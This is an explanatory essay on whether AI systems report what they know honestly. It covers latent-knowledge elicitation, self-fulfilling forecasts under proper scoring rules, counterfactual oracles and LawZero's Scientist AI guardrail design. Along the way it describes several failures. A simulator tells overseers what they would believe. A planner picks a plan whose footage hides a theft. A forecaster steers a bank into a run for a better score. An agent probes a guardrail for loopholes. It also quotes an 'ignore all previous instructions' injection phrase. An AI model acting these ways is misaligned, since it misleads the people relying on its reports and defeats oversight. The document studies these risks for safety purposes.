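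A preference for simplicity in training might lead to honest answers. Christiano and colleagues point out that the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason about the vault, while the translator needs only something like a dictionary that connects the predictor's concepts to human ones. But the model of human reasoning stays the same size, whereas the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's concepts become less like ours. Finding the diamond is easy if the predictor represents solid objects, and much harder if it represents atoms or fields. A preference for simplicity could therefore produce honest answers from modest systems and simulated answers from the most capable ones.

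A preference for speed has a similar weakness. The simulator has to repeat a person's reasoning for each question, while the translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. But in a very large predictor, finding and combining the relevant pieces could take longer than imitating a person. The 2026 theorems avoid these complications by assuming that the system and the evaluator describe the world with the same variables, so their negative results hold even where translation should be easy.

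Christiano and colleagues found a possible failure for every method they tried, but their standard was very high: they rejected a method if they could describe any plausible case, however unlikely, in which it would fail. This is a sensible way to look for a guarantee, but it does not show that ordinary training would usually fail. Christiano estimated a roughly 50% chance that some method could meet the standard.

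Language models may learn to simulate a person more easily than the vault's reporter would, because pre-training already gives them much of the human model that a simulator needs. Free-form answers also give a system a reason to model the person, since a correct answer can be phrased in many ways. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* notes that a system trained to match a person's wording needs a fairly good understanding of how that person thinks. Asking for "yes" or "no" would remove this reason to model the person.

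Chance could also affect the outcome. In an arithmetic experiment by Harris and colleagues, nine training runs differed only in their random seed. Six produced models that became less sycophantic when a label described a stricter evaluator than any used in training, and three did not. The models may also have differed in how well they fitted the training reward, so the experiment is only loosely comparable to the theorem's case of equal scores.

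Developers can also look for evidence inside the system, which neither theorem rules out. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, simple probes of internal activations usually revealed what a model knew even when its answers were false. But it can be difficult to tell whether a probe has found the system's beliefs or some other representation, a general problem that *two challenges for elk* raises. The code checker might represent both whether a program has a bug and whether the engineer will think it has one. Those two facts match on every program she judges correctly, so a probe fitted using only such programs could learn to read either one.

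### Does the simulator need a goal?

When an engineer asks an evaluation simulator whether a program works, it instead answers whether she would think the program works. It does not have to prefer any outcome to do this, and it would give the same answer if nobody were ever going to run the program. Removing a system's goals would therefore not prevent this failure.

The 2026 researchers describe the second theorem as a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system performs well in training but pursues a different goal elsewhere. The "goal" in the proof is a scoring rule, and a system that only predicts the engineer's verdict satisfies it. Even if someone calls matching her verdict the system's goal, that gives no reason to expect the system to hide evidence or resist correction.

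Goals elsewhere can still make the simulator much more dangerous, because a planner may select plans for how good they look. Suppose that one in 1,000 plans for the vault would remove the diamond while leaving perfect footage. If people picked a plan at random, the risk would be 0.1%. A planner that searches 5,000 independent plans has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one of these, and will choose it if its footage looks best. An honest reporter would warn people about that plan, but a simulator would tell them that the diamond was safe, as it would for any plan with perfect footage.

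## Does scoring answers by accuracy instead of approval remove the problem?

Developers can also train a forecasting system without asking people to rate its answers. They wait to see what happens, then score the stated probability against the outcome. The forecast's wording doesn't affect the score, so the confident tone that won high marks from the footbridge reviewers wouldn't raise it. Developers also don't have to use human labels as a stand-in for the truth, because the outcome is the label.

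### Scores that reward honest probabilities

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if every other answer has a worse expected score. The standard example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance loses 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. If the forecast is $p$ and the true chance is $q$, the expected loss is

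$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The first term on the right is the forecaster's error, which is zero only when $p=q$. The second measures how unpredictable the event is. If a joint has a 30% chance of cracking, an honest forecast of 30% has an expected loss of 0.21, while a forecast of 50% has 0.25 and a forecast of zero has 0.30.

The pre-training penalty, $-\log p$, is also strictly proper, so applying it to events instead of text would reward accurate probabilities for those events.

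Scoring answers by accuracy works well for questions whose answers are fixed and can be checked later, such as whether a joint had cracked by its last inspection. A polished error scores as badly as a clumsy one, so training no longer favours it. But developers may have to wait ten years for some of the scores, and good scores on checkable questions don't guarantee honest answers to questions that can't be checked.

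### Two correct forecasts for one bank

The calculation also assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. Forecasts about people often do, because people read them. Researchers call this performative prediction. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), such a prediction may make itself true or false.

Suppose depositors at a shaky bank follow a well-known forecasting system. If it announces a 20% chance of collapse, most of them stay calm and the bank collapses 20% of the time. If it announces 95%, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank collapses 95% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) Both forecasts are self-consistent, which means that each is correct once people have read it. The error term is therefore zero in both cases, and the expected losses are

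$$0.20\times0.80=0.16 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.95\times0.05=0.0475.$$

The forecast that ruins the bank has less than a third of the other forecast's expected loss. The Brier score favours whichever outcome is easier to predict, regardless of what happens to the depositors' savings. If the calm announcement had cut the risk to 2%, its expected loss would have been 0.0196, and the score would have favoured saving the bank.

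Other scoring rules have the same bias. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that under any strictly proper rule, a self-consistent forecast that lies between two others never has the best expected score. They also showed that the best-scoring forecast is usually not self-consistent at all. In their own bank example, announcing a probability $p$ of a run produces a run with probability

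$$f(p)=p-\tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-consistent, but under the Brier score more extreme forecasts do better:

| Forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A forecast of 100% scores best, even though it is ruinous and overstates the risk by about five points. The forecast itself makes the run so likely that the gain in predictability outweighs the error.

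A different scoring rule can only partly correct this. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that when there are two possible outcomes and the forecast has limited influence, a rule can keep the highest-scoring forecast as close to the truth as desired. But the rule must reward accuracy enormously more at some probabilities than at others, and it can still favour one self-consistent forecast over another. They also proved that no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) found a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model with yes-or-no questions and audits.

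### Where the pressure comes from

Training on past events doesn't create pressure to influence events through forecasts, because a new forecast cannot change whether a bank failed last year. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways this pressure could arise even if nobody trains a system on the effects of its forecasts. The system might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Developers or markets might choose among whole systems by their track records. A system trained only on history might keep pursuing a good score in a setting where it can influence events. Developers might also start building powerful systems by some method other than today's small, step-by-step adjustments.

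Selecting a system by its record doesn't require the system to have a goal. Suppose two forecasters each cover 100 banks like the one above, and one always announces 20% while the other always announces 95%. About 20 of the first forecaster's banks collapse, and about 95 of the second's. Both are perfectly calibrated, but customers who compare Brier scores will choose the second. Neither forecaster has to know that its announcements affect depositors. Approval training favoured polished errors through the same blind selection, with a different measure of success.

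A company might also notice the effect and use it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes "performative power", the ability of some firms to use predictions to steer populations towards outcomes more profitable for the firm.

Some training methods avoid selecting forecasts for their effects. Developers can record what happened after one forecast, treat those results as fixed while they adjust the system, and then repeat with the new forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, this leads to a self-consistent forecast without favouring the most predictable one. In their bank example, a forecast that starts at 50% drifts down to 10%, while one that starts at 70% drifts up to 90%. The training doesn't steer the bank towards a run, but what happens to the bank still depends on the starting forecast. Consequence-invariant training, proposed for Scientist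 AI, goes further by ensuring that no training signal depends on what a prediction causes once it is released.

### Accurate answers that harm the reader

*Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* describes a patient who commits suicide after being told that death is certain, an extreme case of a self-fulfilling answer. Suppose the patient would have had a 60% chance of dying after hearing an honest 60% forecast. That forecast has an expected Brier loss of 0.24, while the announcement of certain death has a loss close to zero because the patient's reaction makes it true.

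A specialist who analysed the weld could have shown that the approval-trained report on the footbridge was wrong. But a specialist who compared the bank forecast with what happened would find it accurate. To see the harm, the specialist would have to know what would have happened after a different announcement, which nobody observes.

More careful readers would not help much either. It is sensible to withdraw money from a bank that has a 95% chance of collapsing, but the depositors' withdrawals bring the bank down. Under the definition used for the footbridge, nobody has fooled the depositors, because the answer they accepted was correct, but they have still lost their bank because of it.

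### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed removing the reward for influencing events. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. The oracle gives an answer, and a random device occasionally decides to hide it. They call this an erasure.
2. After an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the event and scores the answer with a proper rule.
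3. Otherwise, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The reward is $R=I_E\,S(F,o)$, where $I_E$ is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise, and $S(F,o)$ scores the answer $o$ against the true value $F$. The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so its best strategy is to predict what will happen in that case, and it gains nothing by causing a bank run. This holds even for a highly intelligent oracle that wants to maximise its reward, as long as it cannot tamper with the automatic scoring.

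The oracle learns only when its answer is erased. If one answer in 100 is erased, collecting 1,000 scored examples takes about 100,000 questions. A machine must also be able to score the answers without anyone reading them. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, for example, doctors must test the treatment after an erasure. People must also not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first might then predict a world in which they read the second one's answer.

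The most basic drawback is that the answer describes what would happen if nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after the network predicted 6. A published prediction of 10.5 would have matched the resulting profit. The network's error fell to zero on the hidden answers but not on the published ones.

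Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that an answer predicting what would happen if no one read it describes the wrong world, since the person asking knows they will read it. This objection is serious for an investor who wants to know next year's profit, but it matters much less for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will prove false because someone acts on them. If a footbridge joint will crack unless someone reinforces it, the county engineer needs to know that, even though the warning should lead to a repair that prevents the crack.

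Armstrong and O'Rourke also considered limiting an oracle to a short list of safe answers, which people would read and score. This makes it harder for the oracle to persuade people to release it, but a one-word answer can still start a bank run. They advise against asking such an oracle any question where naming an unlikely outcome could make it likely.

### Forecasts for each possible decision

Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each decision people might make. Suppose the footbridge joint has a 90% chance of cracking if the county leaves it alone and a 2% chance if the county reinforces it, and the county will reinforce it if the forecast is above 50%. No single forecast is then correct. A forecast of 90% leads the county to reinforce the joint and has an expected loss of 0.79, while a forecast near 50% has an expected loss of only about 0.25 but tells the engineer almost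 nothing. Two conditional forecasts, 90% without reinforcement and 2% with it, are both correct whatever the county does. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) showed that this approach works in general if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision.

However, conditional forecasts create a new reason to lie. Suppose one rescue plan would save the bank 50% of the time and another 25%, and a regulator picks whichever plan has the higher forecast. Honest forecasts lead to the better plan and an expected Brier loss of 0.25. If the forecaster instead gives the better plan a 20% chance, the regulator picks the worse one, and the expected loss falls to about 0.19. Nobody tests the false forecast because the regulator rejected that plan. The regulator therefore accepts a wrong answer, even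 though approval doesn't affect the score. The numbers come from an example that Boeken and colleagues adapted from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm.

Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent such problems in general, and they examined two alternatives. One rewards the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out. This aligns the forecaster's interests with the regulator's, but someone has to assign a value to every outcome, and the forecaster now has a stake in what happens. The other removes the unpredictability term $q(1-q)$ from the loss and scores only the error. Both self-consistent bank forecasts would then score zero, so neither would have an advantage. But estimating the error without bias requires at least two outcomes for each decision that occurs, and a particular bank provides only one.

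Hudson proposes making predictors compete. Each one's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals, so a predictor can't raise its score by making the world more predictable for all of them equally. If one predictor understates how well the better rescue plan would work, another can gain by forecasting the plan's outcome correctly. In a simulated task with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson deliberately trained some models on how their predictions affected the choice of action. They became good at predicting the outcomes of the actions the simulated user chose, but worse at predicting outcomes across all the actions. The user's results stopped improving early. Models trained in competition did not develop this problem, and competition also reduced it in models that already had it. Hudson's proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities, which real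 forecasters do not.

### Answering with a range

When several forecasts are self-consistent, choosing one of them can determine what happens. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing without regard to the consequences, for example by picking the prediction that is least specific about the future. Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities under a rule fixed in advance. The set must contain the actual probability whichever part of it readers believe and act on, and it must contain nothing else. The oracle reports the smallest set that meets these conditions.

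Heitzig illustrates this with a startup whose investors read the forecast, so that success probabilities of 10%, 80% and 90% are all self-consistent. If the oracle gave no information, the startup would have a 40% chance of success. The smallest set then runs from 10% to about 26%, with a few isolated values up to 40%, and leaves out both optimistic forecasts. A variant that must include every self-consistent forecast gives the whole range from 10% to 90%. Either rule leaves the oracle no choice, but the designers must choose the rule, and the founder would probably find it easier to raise money under the second.

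## Can a predictor be built that neither seeks approval nor imitates people?

Forecasts can be scored for accuracy only once the outcome is known. For most of what people want to know, the most plentiful evidence is what others have written. Scientist AI is LawZero's attempt to learn from that writing without imitating it and without having people rate the answers. Its core is a predictor that takes a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and returns the probability that it is true. Bengio and colleagues make the fullest case for the design, which has three stages: preparing the data, training the predictor and deciding which answers to release.

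### Recording who said what

LawZero calls the first stage contextualisation. It records direct measurements, proved theorems and program outputs in the training data as facts. It records everything else as communication acts, each stating that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Flat Earth Society, whose website falsely says that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The data records only that the society made this claim. Whether the claim is true becomes a latent variable, which the predictor cannot observe and has to infer.

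Fornasiere and colleagues imagine someone flooding the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat". A language model trained on that text would learn to repeat the sentence, and every extra copy would make this tendency harder to remove. A predictor trained on contextualised data would treat an extra copy only as more evidence about the people who post it. It has to explain the posts together with the rest of its data, including measurements of the planet, and a group of people with a false belief explains all of this better than a flat Earth does.

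In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio responded to the objection that today's chatbots rarely endorse a flat Earth. He agreed that they usually reject conspiracy theories they recognise, but said the greater worry was errors and biases that most people share. These shared errors and biases are also the harder test for contextualisation, as the footbridge example shows.

The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability you get by starting with each hypothesis's initial plausibility and adjusting it for how well the hypothesis predicts the data. Suppose the predictor starts out 80% confident that a type of welded joint is sound, then reads ten reports that call it sound. If the reports come from inspectors who write "sound" 90% of the time when a joint is sound and 30% of the time when it isn't, each report triples the odds that it is sound, and ten reports raise them from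 4 to 1 to about 236,000 to 1. But if the reports come from sellers who write "sound" 95% of the time whatever the joint is like, the odds stay at 4 to 1 however many reports the predictor reads.

The odds also stay the same if the reports come from honest inspectors who cannot detect fatigue. An ideal predictor would therefore treat the footbridge reviewers' blind spot as a fact about the reviewers and would not copy it. It would first have to discover the blind spot, which records of joints that cracked after good reports would reveal. Without such records, it might mistake ten inspectors who cannot detect fatigue for ten competent ones and become almost certain of something false.

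### From explanations to answers

Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly for all the statements people might ask about, so LawZero wants to train a neural network to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues require the training penalty to reach zero only when the network's answers match the posterior, but they don't give a finished formula. The network starts from random weights because an existing language model has already learned from text in the ordinary form.

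Whenever the data record that someone claimed X, training makes the network assign a probability to X itself as a possible cause of the claim. The network is therefore trained to estimate what is true even in subjects where the data consist almost entirely of opinions. Later, the county engineer can use the factual form to ask whether the joint is sound, since the communication form would only predict what somebody would say.

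A second learned component, the explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might bear on a question. Asked whether the footbridge will stand for forty years, it might propose "the weakest weld will survive forty years of footsteps". Suppose the predictor gives that statement a 30% chance. It gives the bridge a 95% chance of standing if the statement is true and a 5% chance if it is false. The answer is then

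$$0.3\times0.95+0.7\times0.05=0.32.$$

The explainer chooses which statements to consider, but the predictor supplies all the probabilities. The system can average over several sets of statements, and the engineer can read them as the reasons for the answer.

Before releasing an answer, the system uses the same network to run the guardrail check described in the first section. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether a procedure would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%. It then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to a harm the designers have listed. That is far above the risk of staying silent, so the user receives only the word "noprediction".

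### Keeping consequences out of training

Contextualisation is LawZero's defence against imitation. The predictor still learns how dishonest sellers write, because it has to predict their brochures, but it is not trained to answer factual questions as a seller would. LawZero expects contextualisation to also help against users who try to hijack the system. The system treats a command such as "ignore all previous instructions" as a record that somebody wrote those words, and because it was never trained to obey text, it should not follow the command.

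Consequence-invariant training defends against approval-seeking by preventing the predictor from learning from the effects of its answers, including overseers' ratings. Reviewers who like reassuring reports therefore cannot make them more common by rating them highly.

Developers may not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what its answers cause, or what someone expects or wants them to cause. The ban covers choosing between saved versions of the network as well as adjusting its weights. The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. The guardrail depends on these forecasts. If people later observe what an answer led to, they can add the observation to the data for a new training run.

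Bengio and colleagues suggest one way to build such a predictor. One part of the training penalty would train the network to explain past records. Another part, which could not change those explanations, would train it to extend them to the future. The network could then never improve a forecast's score by distorting its explanations of the past.

They also give a mathematical version of the requirement, based on swapping futures that are equally likely given the past. Training must treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. In their example, a marker moves one step left or right at a time, and the released forecast sets the chance of a step to the right anywhere between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so a forecaster could use accurate forecasts to steer the marker to position 10, by making steps to the right more likely when it is below 10 and steps to the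 left more likely when it is above. The symmetry here swaps left and right. A predictor that respects it and favours right at position 5 must favour left just as strongly at position −5, so it can't bring the marker to 10 from every starting position.

The same predictor could still pull the marker to position 0, because that behaviour is the same when mirrored, so the symmetry rules out only some steering. Bengio and colleagues call the mathematical requirement strong and hard to test from the outside, and they have not yet shown that their two-part penalty satisfies it.

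The ban also applies to only one training run at a time. If ten companies each trained a predictor this way and customers kept the one whose forecasts they found most agreeable, approval would again determine which system stayed in use.

### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

Even if no signal rewards harmful answers, training might produce a harmful predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues derive a limit on the probability of this. They fix a harmful event, such as a system escaping human control, and call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set amount. They then sort all possible predictors into levels by their training penalty, or loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. At every step of training,

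$$P(\text{the predictor is dangerous}) \le C \times R.$$

$R$ is the largest share of randomly initialised networks at any one loss level that are dangerous predictors. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a level. As an invented example, if at most one network in a billion is dangerous at any level, and training makes dangerous ones up to a thousand times more common, the chance that training produces a dangerous one is at most one in a million. If training can make them a billion times more common, the limit is 1, which is true of any probability.

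The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends mainly on the reasons for expecting $R$ and $C$ to be small. $R$ should be small because serious harm requires many errors in the same direction. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, which would have to misjudge 100 important turns of conversation with each of 100 users to cause such harm. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 errors would be $10^{-20000}$.

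This figure depends heavily on the errors being independent. Suppose one predictor in 10,000 had learned the general rule that a gentle conversation is harmless. Each of those predictors would make most or all of the 10,000 errors for the same reason, and $R$ could be as large as one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues say their figure is only an illustration and the theorem does not assume independence. They also acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much less rare if the harmful errors match kinds of error that are common at a given loss.

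The case for a small $C$ is that nothing in consequence-invariant training points towards the dangerous predictors. They could become more common only if they shared some feature that training favours for other reasons. Simplicity could be such a feature, since an evaluation simulator follows one rule and repeats its evaluator's mistakes every time. If training favours that rule because it is simple, it also favours a set of coordinated errors, even though it has no signal about their consequences.

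Nobody has measured either factor, and Bengio and colleagues say neither can be computed directly in practice. They propose searching for dangerous predictors at the loss levels where training tends to end up. Finding many would refute the claim that $R$ is small, but finding none would not establish it. The most important levels are the hardest to sample, because a random network almost never has the loss of a well-trained one. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, describes the chance of a dangerous system as extremely small under clearly stated conditions, but the theorem that supplies those conditions does not give a number for that chance.

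Two further conditions concern the posterior. Whether a predictor counts as dangerous depends on the risk the posterior would assign to using it, so a predictor that ignores a hazard can pass as safe if the data contain no sign of that hazard. The guardrail must also be adequate when the predictor matches the posterior perfectly, because many individually acceptable releases could add up to a large risk. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.05, and these increases simply added, a risk of 0.1% would become about 13%. Bengio and colleagues leave the rules for dividing a limit on total risk among releases to future work.

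### One wrong answer about one bridge

The safety bound concerns harms that need many coordinated underestimates of risk, or a few very large ones. It does not address the county engineer's problem, which is a single wrong "yes". LawZero says the argument does not cover one-off honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or agents built on top of the predictor.

The definition of danger refers to the resulting harm and does not require a plan, so it might cover a predictor that repeats a mistake for every bridge of the same type and approves 1,000 weak ones. But one false belief about welds would be enough to cause all 1,000 errors, and the argument for rarity is weakest in this case.

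A separate argument about accuracy protects against isolated errors in which the predictor is overconfident, for example when it gives a probability above 95% and the posterior is below 90%. Bengio and colleagues show that the share of questions with this problem approaches zero as training continues, if the predictor's answers converge on the posterior for the questions people ask. Even then, rare questions may get overconfident answers, and a question about a new type of joint could easily be one of them.

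Matching the posterior also does not guarantee a true answer. If the data make ten blind inspectors look competent, the posterior probability that the joint is sound will be close to 1, and an honest predictor will report that even if the joint is not sound.

Scientist AI would still avoid one problem with approval training, which pushes errors towards places where overseers cannot see them. It would give a bare probability, which has no reassuring tone and has not been selected for getting past reviewers. A wrong 99% would therefore usually be an ordinary mistake, and would not count as fooling the engineer. Scientist AI's errors would be concentrated where the written record is thin or where nearly everyone is wrong. Overseers often cannot see errors there either, but approval training would not be making them more numerous or more convincing.

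### Who decides what counts as a fact?

Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualisation must achieve, but they don't provide a completed algorithm for it. The hard part is deciding which statements to enter as facts. Their definition covers measurements, program outputs and proofs, yet one of their examples of a verified fact is that the Earth orbits the Sun, and LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Both statements are true, but neither is a single measurement, so somebody has to judge that the evidence is good enough to enter them as facts. Somebody making the same judgement in 1930 might well have accepted the false claim that continents do not move.

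A false statement in the factual form does more damage than a false communication act. The posterior assigns a recorded fact probability 1, so contrary evidence cannot lower it, and the predictor must explain that evidence some other way.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a small percentage of errors among the facts would not make much difference. That is plausible for random errors, but much less so for errors that follow a pattern, such as accepting every structural report with correct load calculations, because the predictor would learn the pattern as a truth about bridges. It would then learn the evaluator's mistakes from the labels, even without ratings. The labeller may also be another AI system. When the interviewer suggested that language models could sort the data and list the facts, with some human oversight, Bengio said that this was the plan for an early version. Current language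 models have usually been through approval training themselves.

The safeguard is to classify strictly, and the paper treats statements as communication acts by default. A strict labeller would record every structural report as something an engineer said. This would keep the reviewers' mistakes from entering as facts, but it would also leave the predictor with very few facts about fatigue. The predictor would have to learn what the factual form means mostly from theorems, programs and laboratory measurements, then apply that meaning to bridges. Bengio said in the same interview that the verified facts serve mainly to teach the form, and that the method could not work without any.

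In unfamiliar cases, "the joint is sound" might come to mean "competent engineers would call the joint sound". The predictor would then be an evaluation simulator even though every record in its data was correct. The impossibility theorems do not rule this out. Bengio and colleagues reply that the same words appear in measurements, translations, contradictions and claims by many different people. A single ordinary meaning explains all these uses more simply, and fits the evidence better, than a hidden meaning would.

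This reply is strong where the data record that experts were wrong. If engineers called a joint sound and an inspection later found it cracked, the two meanings give different answers, and only the ordinary one matches the inspection. The reply is weaker for mistakes nobody has discovered yet, because both meanings fit the data equally well there. The hidden meaning may also add little complexity, since a predictor trained to explain what people say already models what they conclude.

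In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) was asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, and named this kind of drift in meaning. He had arguments against this happening but could not completely rule it out, and suggested testing whether the predictor's statements mean what an ordinary language model would take them to mean. Such a test could catch a meaning that had become bizarre, but it would probably miss a drift towards expert opinion, since the ordinary model learned from the same experts.

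An ideal posterior would give some weight to both meanings. Where they led to different answers, it would be less certain, and the guardrail could withhold the action. Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to handle ambiguity this way. But almost any plan too complicated for people to follow does harm under some interpretation. A guardrail that acted on every such interpretation would block much of the work for which people want a system more capable than themselves, and one that left out the less likely interpretations might leave out the correct one.

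### Can the explainer fool the predictor?

Fornasiere and colleagues call the two components the generator and the estimator, and require strict neutrality only from the estimator. The generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments, because nothing it writes has any effect until the estimator approves it. They compare this to proof systems in computer science, in which a weak but reliable verifier can use a powerful prover's advice without trusting the prover.

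The comparison depends on the verifier. A mathematical verifier checks each step by exact rules, so a prover can't get an invalid proof accepted by being more cunning. But a neural network used as a verifier makes mistakes. Training a component on its approval would be approval training again, with a machine as the overseer, and the component would learn to find those mistakes.

Bengio and colleagues avoid this in the explainer by rewarding it for proposing statements that help to account for the data, not for making the predictor confident. If the predictor were perfectly consistent, its probabilities would average out to the same answer whichever statement the explainer proposed.

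With a real predictor the choice could matter a great deal. Suppose the explainer ignores the weld and proposes "the load calculations are correct". The predictor gives this a 98% chance, and gives the bridge a 95% chance of standing if it is true and 10% if it is false. The answer is now

$$0.98\times0.95+0.02\times0.10=0.933,$$

compared with 32% when the explainer raised the weld. (All these numbers are invented.) Every individual probability might look reasonable to the engineer. The two answers show that the predictor is inconsistent, since it cannot believe both, and the training penalty punishes such inconsistencies. But it can punish only those that training uncovers, and an explainer that rarely mentions fatigue would rarely uncover this one.

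The danger is greater when the guardrail checks an outside agent, which has its own reasons to seek approval. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a contest between a guardrail and a fully adversarial agent is "hopeless", because an imperfect guardrail always has some loophole. An agent trained by reinforcement learning on records of what the guardrail rejected might find one. Bengio's first remedy is for the predictor to estimate how reliable each of its answers is and to refuse when the estimate is low. This helps as long as the agent cannot find cases where that estimate is also wrong. The longer-term remedy is to train the agent and the guardrail together, so that training never pushes the agent into areas where the guardrail is unreliable. That would not help with LawZero's first planned use, which is to put the guardrail around agents that other companies have trained.

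### Silence instead of lies

Bengio claims that the system may withhold something it knows but will not lie. This is a narrower claim than having solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which LawZero does not say it has done. In his argument, the predictor sorts statements into true, false and unknown. It trains on statements that are certainly true or certainly false, and with enough data and computation it learns to call a statement true only if it follows from what the predictor was given. At worst, it might learn to reveal only what people could have deduced for themselves and call the rest unknown. Users could then rely on its confident answers but would learn nothing from an answer of "unknown".

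Most questions about harm have no certain answer, so Bengio rephrases them as questions about probability. For example, he asks whether the posterior probability that a bridge will fail is between 90% and 95%, rather than whether it will fail. The question about probability has a definite answer, which a powerful enough system could deduce, and a guardrail needs only this kind of answer.

The promise holds in the limit of unlimited data and computation, which no real predictor would have. It also relies on the factual form keeping its ordinary meaning. If a predictor had come to report expert opinion instead, it would confidently repeat the experts' errors where they were confidently wrong about fatigue, rather than go silent.

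Because the predictor states its reasoning in ordinary language, users can question the part of its knowledge that language can express. Bengio and colleagues accept that the network might also contain beliefs that never appear in any statement, but they argue that safety does not require access to all of them. Hidden beliefs could make the predictor dangerous only by producing a pattern of wrong answers about risk, and the safety bound already applies to such patterns. The strength of this argument therefore depends on the factors $C$ and $R$, which have not been measured.

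Silence is also not always safe. Bengio and colleagues assume that saying nothing leads to inaction. That works for a planned bridge, but if the county asks about a bridge that people already use, inaction leaves it open. They say such cases need a separate analysis.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique of the plan, argues that a system cannot learn what causes what by observation alone, because a correlation may have several explanations and only an experiment can separate them. LawZero replies that the predictor can learn from experiments other people have run. Bengio said in the interview that any record of an agent acting and seeing the result would serve as data. Where two theories fit all the records equally well, Fornasiere and colleagues want the system to average over them without seeking more evidence. This would make it less useful for new science but would not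 make it misleading. A comment beneath the critique suggests assuming that people are usually right when they say that one thing causes another, but that would bring back the dependence on human judgement that contextualisation tries to remove.

Another objection in the critique is that a system trained on human writing can always end up playing a malicious character. Contextualisation is a direct response to this, provided the network is trained on contextualised data from the start. The versions LawZero can afford soonest may not meet that condition. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the mathematical guarantees require training from scratch and are lost when an existing model is fine-tuned. Starting from a base model would avoid the habits RLHF instils, but the model would still have been trained entirely to imitate people.

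### What LawZero has tested

The 2026 paper reports no experiments with a trained predictor. It leaves tests of contextualisation, the predictor's caution and its grasp of the factual form to future work. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* said researchers were still building the system.

Bengio outlined two kinds of experiment in the interview. In one, LawZero would train models with fewer than about 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same raw data. In the other, it would fine-tune a larger existing model and measure whether deception falls as fine-tuning continues. The only result Bengio mentioned was that most of the open models the group had tried did worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on anything, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those benchmarks.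 This makes it harder to show that the new training does not make models less capable.

A fall in deception scores would be encouraging, but it would not show whether the factual form means what LawZero intends. To test that, experimenters would need questions that experts got wrong, as later measurements proved. They could train the predictor on the experts' claims without the measurements, then ask it about the facts. A predictor that had learned only to report expert opinion would confidently repeat the mistake, while one that worked as designed would at least be unsure.

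## Do designs without goals at least remove deliberate deception?

A predictor like Scientist AI might repeat the experts' mistakes about welds, but it presumably would not be trying to get bridges built. Much of the appeal of systems without goals is that they should not lie on purpose, even if they make errors. Whether they can deceive deliberately depends partly on what counts as deception, which researchers define in several ways.

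### What counts as deception

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a definition of deception that Ward had developed with other colleagues. One agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver does not believe it. Belief and intention are both defined by behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim was false. It intends an outcome if it would be content to change its behaviour once that outcome was guaranteed anyway.

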